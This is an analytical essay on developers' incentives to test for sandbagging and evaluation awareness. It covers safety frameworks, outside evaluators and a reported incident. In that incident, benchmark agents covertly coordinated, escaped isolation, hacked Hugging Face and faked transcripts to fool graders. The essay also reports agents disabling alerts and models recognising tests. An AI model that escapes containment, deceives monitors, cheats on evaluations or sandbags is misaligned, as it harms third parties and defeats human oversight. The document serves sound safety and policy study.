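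Founders and staff may also want to know whether their models sandbag or recognize evaluations because they care about safety. This would explain some of what developers have published, such as Anthropic's suppression experiment and the work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on models that reason about how they will be graded. Concern for safety can outweigh a commercial reason to stay ignorant, though it is not itself commercial demand. It may also lead a company to hire people who would object if it stopped checking for these behaviors.

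### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest commercial argument for checking models for sandbagging and evaluation awareness is that not knowing can be very expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the hacking benchmark ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

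OpenAI traces the problem to May, when agents in training discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They then found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a server failure in early July did not understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up their message board again.

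Many of the agents were stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Some agents searched other companies' systems for answers. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them along with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

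Most of the agents had already cheated to find the secret string they needed. They kept going because they believed the marking program also checked how they had solved the task. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security alerts first revealed the agents' activity on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face the next day. METR and Redwood Research later ran their own investigation. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

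OpenAI had some of the evidence but did not pass it to the right people, and it had left its best monitors switched off where they were needed. It had not hidden a result or refused to test, but outsiders could easily mistake such a failure for deliberate concealment.

As a result, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research systems until it had built a safer way to do so. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune notes that work on customer products continued, so the immediate loss of sales was probably smaller than the disruption to research.

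In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several previously unknown flaws, some of which let agents reach the internet. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

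A company that pays agents to attack its own systems clearly wants to know about some of its failures.

### Whether the new interest reaches sandbagging

Some people in AI safety argue that the incident increased how much developers will spend on safety for business reasons. They think a company spends until further safety work stops paying for itself, and that a visible disaster makes more of that work worthwhile. They warn donors that funding research a developer would soon do anyway may achieve little.

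How far this goes depends on how likely a hidden problem is to come to light by itself. Let q be that likelihood and L the cost to the developer if it happens, including any safeguards it then has to add. Finding the problem first avoids an expected loss of q × L, so:

Private value = p × d × (B + q × L − C) − k

With the invented figures used before (p = 0.1, d = 0.5, B = $20m, C = $100m and k = $2m) and L at $400m, the search breaks even if q is 0.3. If q is 0.05, the developer still expects to lose $5m by searching.

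An agent that breaks into another company has a victim and leaves traces, so q is fairly high. A model that deliberately fails a hacking test leaves only a low score. Normal use may never reveal that it can hack, and if a criminal uses it for an attack, investigators may not trace the attack to the model. The incident therefore gave developers a much stronger reason to look for visible misbehaviour than for sandbagging.

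OpenAI's response fits this. It is training models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their permissions during long jobs, and it has expanded its monitoring. The problems its automated auditors have since found are of the same visible kind. Infobae describes an agent that tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and an earlier case in which an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages.

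The interest does seem to extend to some kinds of evaluation awareness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were reasoning about how a test would be marked, so OpenAI now has a practical reason to study such reasoning. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI argued for combining fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, partly because stronger models notice artificial tests and adapt to them.

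There is less sign of a commercial push on sandbagging. According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that a model with bad aims might lower its scores to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. That shows concern at one developer, but the concern could come from conviction or the company's safety commitments as easily as from the cost of incidents.

The Hugging Face agents were doing nearly the opposite of sandbagging, since they went to extreme lengths to pass a test. A serious incident involving a model that had deliberately failed a test might create demand for sandbagging research. But the developer might attribute the low score to under-elicitation and pay for better elicitation instead.

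## Promises that take effect when a model reaches a set capability

When a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model, much of the resulting burden comes from the developer's own promises. These promises, called capability-triggered commitments, state what a developer will do once one of its models reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI sets out its promises in the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, though some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

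A promise that takes effect at a set capability has four parts: a threshold, a test for it, a finding on whether the model has reached it, and a duty that applies if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking, High and the more severe Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

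OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a set score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow these with what it calls deep dives, such as attacks led by human experts or trials by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has promised to have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the promise also covers development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

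These promises create demand for good tests, because a model that sandbags can score too low to trigger safeguards it needs. But they also give companies a reason to avoid high scores, which oblige them to add costly safeguards. Both incentives would be weaker for a company that had promised nothing.

The automated tests also come first, so a model that underperforms on them might never undergo the more expensive deep dive. If no automated score reaches its mark, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. The group considers how reliable the tests were and can order a deep dive anyway, but it would first have to suspect that a low score was wrong.

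### What the frameworks ask of a test

On paper, OpenAI's framework handles refusals and under-elicitation well. Testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights (the files needed to run it), testers would also try training it further, because an attacker could do the same.

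The framework requires less on sandbagging, which OpenAI made a Research Category with no threshold of its own. OpenAI defines sandbagging broadly, as any ability and tendency to respond to tests in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions, so the category includes a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The company promises to invest in rigorous tests for its Research Categories and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. This promise is a direct, if vague, source of demand for the research. It has led to at least some reporting, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* has a section with an update on sandbagging.

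Under the framework, testers could respond by finding a form of elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or OpenAI could use a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. In the earlier example, a model solves 20 of 200 hacking challenges, and a score of 100 would require tighter safeguards. If testers can show that it held back on at most 60 challenges, the upper bound is 80 and the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If they can't tell which failures were deliberate, the upper bound is 200 and the model needs tighter safeguards.

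Applied strictly, this rule would give a developer a commercial reason to pay for sandbagging detection, because every failure it could show was genuine would lower the bound. But a developer that never looks for sandbagging has no reason to apply the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, welcomed the new research categories but expressed concern that models would undermine safeguards in hard-to-notice ways and that OpenAI had no real plan for this.

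Anthropic's 2025 policy required a broader argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, using evidence about the model's abilities and alignment. Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and safety roadmaps in February 2026. Its 2026 Risk Report discusses both sandbagging and evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind had a sound outline of a plan for misaligned models in 2025, but it had published too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the plan would work.

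Each company decides for itself whether its tests were good enough, and no outsider has a vote. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected breaches. OpenAI promises to bring in outside testers if it thinks a release needs closer study and suitable testers are available. So the people who stand to lose from a high score also decide whether a low one is believable, though they may well decide honestly.

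### Changing the promise instead of avoiding the finding

A developer can still run a test whose result it fears, because it can change what the result obliges it to do. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025, shortly before it had to meet its own security standard, Anthropic had also narrowed the standard to exclude some insiders with access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

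OpenAI's framework also has an exception for competition. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

A reasonable argument for such exceptions is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on. The exceptions have a mixed effect on demand for research. A developer has less to fear from discovering a hidden ability if it can avoid the pause that would follow, but the discovery also does less good. In the private-value formula, a weaker promise reduces both the developer's cost C and the harm E that the discovery prevents.

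A promise can also still lack key details when a model reaches the set capability. For Critical hacking ability, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet done so. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

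Astra may have reached the Critical level first. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and on 18 August it said it would revise the framework. On 1 September it was still judging Astra against essentially the 2025 definition. By then it had written stricter security requirements, and it allowed work on Astra that met them.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It stopped some work until it had defined the safeguards that work needed, but the promise as written was to halt development, and some work on Astra evidently continued. OpenAI also did not formally class Astra as Critical until it believed its safeguards were sufficient for release, and by then the classification no longer required a halt. That may be a sensible way to handle an uncertain result, but it gave OpenAI considerable control over when the duty to halt began.

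### What the Astra findings cost OpenAI

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company reached its August conclusion the night before publishing it, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, says in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements.

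The finding led directly to the extra monitoring of Astra's tool use. Some of the other changes came from OpenAI's effort to tighten its security after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it first and that most paying customers would follow, but not users on the free tier or the cheapest plan. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to more defenders. It also warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Customers who use Astra for long unattended jobs would probably notice this most.

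These burdens were real, but OpenAI could sell the ability that caused them. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, as Critical and offered it to selected security teams. For a security team, the rating is a fair description of what it is buying. Researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla classed as high-severity.

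OpenAI ran further tests on Astra that each made a commercially unwelcome conclusion more likely, which counts against the simple view that developers avoid dangerous findings. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have come from answers it had seen in training, and OpenAI could have dismissed the score for that reason. Instead it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra was less likely to have seen these flaws before. It still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then ran the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system.

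The case is weaker evidence about hidden abilities, because a developer can be open about an obvious ability and still have little interest in looking for a hidden one. Astra did not conceal its hacking skill, so OpenAI did not have to pay for a search. Concealing the result would also have been risky for OpenAI, because outside testers were going to examine the model and the state of Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

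### The self-improvement rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates the model High for AI self-improvement, Critical for hacking, and High for biology and chemistry. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement.

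Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model counts as High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only safeguard the framework requires at this level is a High standard of security. OpenAI already had to meet that standard because of the model's other abilities, so the new rating added almost no requirements under the text of the framework.

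OpenAI did more than the text required by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening the containment of models in training and testing. Neither measure seems to have made the product more expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, though better efficiency could have offset an added cost.

It would be harder for OpenAI to admit that a model had reached the Critical level in self-improvement, which means, roughly, fully automated AI research. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same duty applies to Critical ability in biology, which includes helping an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. Finding that ability could stop OpenAI's research, and it would have few legitimate buyers, unlike hacking skill. By the private-value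 formula, this is the ability a developer has the strongest reason not to look for.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra were inconsistent. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and slightly higher on those for Critical. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. The tests may have measured different things. At least one commentator suspects instead that the model recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not, but nobody has established this.

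OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology, and is developing four scenarios to plan its safeguards. These preparations suggest that OpenAI isn't determined to avoid finding such an ability. But OpenAI expects this finding, and preparing for it is easier than searching for an ability when its tests have shown no sign of it.

### From missing abilities to sufficient safeguards

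Until the spring of 2025, leading developers generally argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement. By late summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might be dangerous in biology. They now argued that the models were safe enough because of their safeguards, mainly filters that block harmful answers and security against theft of the model weights.

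This argument doesn't require a developer to know what its model can do. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" three models as High in hacking and biology. With a precautionary designation like this, a developer applies the safeguards because it can't rule out the ability, without claiming to have found it.

A low score brings much less reward if a developer adds filters whenever a model might have a dangerous ability. A model that sandbags gets the same filters, and a developer that runs a weak test saves nothing. Such a developer has in effect accepted the reversed burden of proof described earlier, under which good research could be profitable because it would free harmless models from expensive safeguards.

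The profit may not last, however, because safeguards get cheaper with use. In its framework, OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that filters cost $100m to build for a developer's first dangerous model and $5m to adapt for each later one. A test with a 40% chance of clearing a model is worth $40m before the developer has built the filters and only $2m afterwards. If the test costs $2m, the developer gains nothing by running it once the filters exist, and can keep them on without finding out whether the model needs them.

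The public would still benefit from knowing how capable the model is. Filters that stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests may be enough for a model that gives vague advice about a pathogen, but not for one that gives complete instructions. A model that its developer treats as High may also be hiding a Critical ability, which calls for stronger safeguards. The developer therefore now benefits from a low score at the Critical threshold instead of the High one, and a finding at Critical would require the most from the developer.

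It also matters whether the safeguards work. In 2025, OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their filters could withstand attack. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its own filters. xAI said it had added filters for weapons-related requests, but its model did not refuse direct questions about how to make sarin, a nerve agent. A poorly supported claim that safeguards are sufficient is no more reassuring than a claim, based on a weak test, that a model lacks a capability.

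### Who should have to prove what

*Shifting the burden of proof* argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and that a government body, or one that a government approves, should review the evidence. The paper is a reply to the idea that a company should be free to release a model as long as a small group of outside testers finds nothing wrong with it.

One reason is that the harm from a dangerous AI could be permanent and vastly greater than the harm from a delay. Tests may also never detect every danger, particularly in models with an incentive to hide it. Outside testers usually have less money, expertise and access than the developer, so relying on them to find the dangers is unwise. The author compares AI with medicine, where a drug company has to test its product and wait for approval before selling it.

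Hidden abilities are also a problem for this proposal, because a developer can't prove that an ability is absent if no test can reliably reveal it. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a drug can't recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The author accepts that nobody knows concretely what evidence would be enough, but thinks that companies should have to work this out and that society should err on the side of caution until they do. Someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely, or who expects AI to bring large benefits soon, will think this too cautious.

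Precautionary designation partly solves this problem, because the developer only has to prove that the safeguards would work if the model had the ability. This is fairly manageable for misuse. Filters and monitors outside the model can't distinguish a tester's requests from a criminal's, so a tester can send thousands of hostile requests and count how many get through. The model's own refusals are less certain evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one of OpenAI's sets of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but a model that recognised the tests might refuse more often in them than in real use.

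It is much harder to show that a capable model won't do harm on its own initiative. OpenAI's framework lists five claims that could support such a case:

- The model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It applies human values even in unfamiliar situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People or other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action.
- The system around the model leaves it no means of doing the harm.

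The claim that a model cannot act alone becomes less believable as models improve. Claims about a model's values and how it follows instructions rest on propensity evaluations, which evaluation awareness can undermine. Oversight and restricted access don't depend on the model having good values, which is a good reason to rely on them more, but OpenAI's agents have already escaped from restricted systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines these approaches, listing alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring.

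OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included a propensity evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym in a simulated environment, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But Astra's reasoning mentioned tests more often than its predecessor's, so the result alone cannot show how Astra would behave when it thought the opportunity was real.

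Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate was not clearly an improvement.

Propensity evaluations can now lead a developer to hold back a product. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the model had recognised those tests and stayed within its limits during them, OpenAI might have released it on schedule.

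## Safety institutes and outside evaluators

An outside body could create demand for research on sandbagging and evaluation awareness by funding it, using its results to test models, or requiring developers to submit to the tests. In the hacking example, where a model solves 20 of 200 challenges, a government could fund a way to tell deliberate failures from genuine ones, and a tester could apply it to the model. But if the developer won't give the tester access to the model, neither the funding nor the method will help test that release.

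A developer may refuse access even when the test is free. With the invented figures used earlier, it expects to lose $4m by allowing a free search, so it will agree only if it would lose more by refusing, perhaps in goodwill with officials or help from government experts. The expected loss from a search grows with the chance of a hidden ability, so voluntary access is least dependable for the models where a search is most needed.

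### Two institutes without the power to insist

The UK AI Security Institute does more for this research than any other body discussed here. The British government founded it in 2023 and by 2025 was giving it roughly £66m a year. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15m fund for outside research. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed to the fund. Alignment is a much wider subject than sandbagging, so the fund's size is a poor guide to how much money reaches research on hidden abilities. The institute also helps fund METR.

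It both funds and uses the research. Its staff helped run the contest between builders and testers of sandbagging models, and it tests new models from several developers. O'Brien reports its results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. But Opus 4.6 said it recognised a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only these statements would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

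UK AISI has no legal right to access any of these models. Developers give it access by agreement, and if one refuses, the institute cannot order it to cooperate or delay the release. The institute can still test the product once it is on sale, but with the developer's filters switched on. It could test Astra's hacking ability without those filters only because OpenAI agreed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has had much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10m for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. O'Brien says CAISI, METR and Apollo Research lack the time and access to test leading models rigorously. He wants Congress to consider requiring developers to provide secure access, and he proposes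 public funding for independent evaluators.

The British institute pays for research and uses it, while the American one mainly uses tests. Neither can require developers to cooperate, but their agreements with developers still have some value, because a company that wants to sell to governments or earn officials' trust has a reason to keep cooperating. That reason gets some models tested, although it is not commercial demand in the strict sense.

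### What the tester must be allowed to do

The most promising methods for exposing sandbagging require more access to a model than a customer has. If the model is closed, meaning the developer has not released its weights, testers need the developer's permission to use almost all of these methods.

| What the tester does | What the developer of a closed model must provide |
|---|---|
| Give the model artificial scenarios and count mentions of a test | Ordinary customer access |
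| Read the model's full reasoning | The unedited reasoning, which customers often cannot see |
| Measure ability without refusals | A version without refusal training or filters |
| Measure or weaken internal signs of test recognition | Access to the model's activations |
| Train away suspected underperformance | The right to train the model |
| Compare test behaviour with real use | Usage records |

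An outside tester with an ordinary account can search a model's output for signs of evaluation awareness, but this is the least effective method. It misses any awareness that the model does not express in words, and Opus 4.6 rarely expressed it. Training recovered Cedar's hidden abilities after prompting had failed, but an outside tester cannot train a closed model this way without the developer's help.

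In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit, compared models' dangerous knowledge with their willingness to share it. They wanted to test models before their developers had added safety measures, but had no access to those versions, so they used chemistry questions mild enough to get past the safety filters. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%.

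The exercise found a real difference in safeguards. It is weaker evidence about ability, because a model that deliberately failed chemistry questions would have appeared to lack the knowledge. The models are now old, but this obstacle remains. Bowen and colleagues wanted government institutes to get model versions without safety measures, under strict security.

Outside evaluators benefit when a developer lets them see a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. That confidence rested partly on OpenAI's word, because METR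 could not independently confirm everything a developer might say about its training and tests.

### Free tokens and other debts

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its income comes from foundations, individual donors, UK AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office to help assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

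The rule on donations used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. She also said that METR needed to hire in order to grow, and needed to raise money in order to hire, because AI companies were offering skilled researchers very high pay. AI companies can therefore unintentionally weaken the organizations that evaluate them by hiring their researchers.

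METR accepts free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. These are hard to do without, because a large evaluation may need hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth and the developer can provide them far more cheaply than a non-profit can buy them. But free tokens are still a benefit that the developer can withdraw.

Outside evaluators depend on developers for permission to test their models, even when their funding comes from elsewhere. Apollo Research's findings on unreleased models, for example, have often been published in developers' system cards. The developer chooses what else the card says and whether to invite Apollo back. In their joint work on covert actions, Apollo could study how special training affected o3 because OpenAI took part and its models were available for that training. An evaluator that fell out with OpenAI would lose the chance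 to do such a study.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside team can learn when a developer cooperates, and how much the developer still controls. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the team spent on OpenAI's premises in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined under a contract with METR. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free use of its models worth about $400,000.

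The original plan was for two days. On the first and second visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team questioned how OpenAI had assembled them. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, for agents that had used the unauthorised message board, and gave the team 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

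The researchers say they significantly expanded and revised the report after both return visits. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent that was organising much of the cheating. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the researchers could not have insisted on returning.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the marking program worked so that they could make a cheat look legitimate, rather than to steal answers.

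This led the agents to attack the records that an outside evaluator relies on. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes that the team saw were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. But a more skilful fake would have been harder to find, and the team's automated search missed some that the researchers knew about. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and were instead trying to fool an automatic marker that they imagined.

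#### What OpenAI kept control of

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. The other, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misconduct.

The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

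The team also could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. There may be good security reasons for that, but the team could only read what the agents had done. It could not test whether the model would behave differently if the task changed or if the model were told more about how it would be scored. Hsu and Arnesen needed that kind of experiment to show that a model's idea of a test's aim changes its score.

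Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team had to give much of the reading to AI agents, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. One reading agent failed to make clear that an attacker had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless description. A second agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The researchers had no specific evidence that either agent was covering up for the attacker, but an outside tester would prefer not to depend on a model that was involved in the incident.

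OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It also limited the report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The team had one useful protection, a statement at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important without agreeing on how to describe the gap, the team could have changed that statement so that readers knew something was missing.

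The protection does not cover questions that nobody asked. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but refusing a fee cannot remove this conflict of interest, because the evaluator wants to be let in next time.

Readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, disagreed about how to judge it. One said that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the full scrutiny. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Others thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's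 account. Both views are reasonable. The report contains much that embarrassed OpenAI and that no outsider could have discovered alone, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether OpenAI's models are safe to keep training.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst of them to find the motives behind the misconduct and the training that produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. The August inquiry explained the motives better than the training behind them.

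### Testing without an invitation

Evaluators avoid most of these problems when a developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, examine its activations and train it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, reported in June 2026 on evaluation awareness in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. It used a well-known test, first developed by Anthropic, that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Within a few months, the Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness and Anthropic's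 Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

The result is a good reason to distrust a reassuring score from these models on that test. It is weaker evidence about tests in general, because the scenario is artificial and well known, and newer models may have been trained on text about it. The recognition score also doesn't measure how much a model changed its behaviour. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, said that if models do game their evaluations, developers' own tests may not reflect how the models will behave in real use.

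Neo didn't need Moonshot's consent to do this work, but it couldn't make Moonshot respond to it, and a customer who wants a cheap model may not care.

DeepSeek's technical report presented its V4 model as competitive with the leading American ones. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found weaker results on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a hacking benchmark and a set of software tasks that CAISI had kept private. CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick only those that made the model look bad.

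CAISI's findings are not all unfavourable, though an American agency might be expected to play down a Chinese product. It found that V4 cost less than other models of similar ability. It also reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was behind even older American models at hacking and software tasks but had improved on earlier open-weight models.

A model that scores low on CAISI's tests could still be withholding a capability, as could one that scores low on its developer's tests. But CAISI, or anyone else, could check DeepSeek V4 Pro by training it on correct answers and seeing whether its hacking score jumped. Only OpenAI can run or permit that check on Astra.

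### What an evaluator measures when it pays for itself

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, pays for its own public evaluations and keeps control of the conclusions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in November 2026, lists results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private so developers cannot train on them, and says it publishes every result.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences. In 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In a test of prompt injection with up to 15 attacks, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

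This evaluator can test models without a developer's invitation. The benchmarks that the tracker and the press describe cover chemical and biological misuse, cheating, prompt injection, flattery, manipulative design, wasted tokens and political bias. None of them tests for sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says that a business running an open-weight model on its own computers wants to know that the model is reasonably well behaved by default. Such a business can lose money through a prompt injection or a model that wastes tokens, so these results are useful to it.

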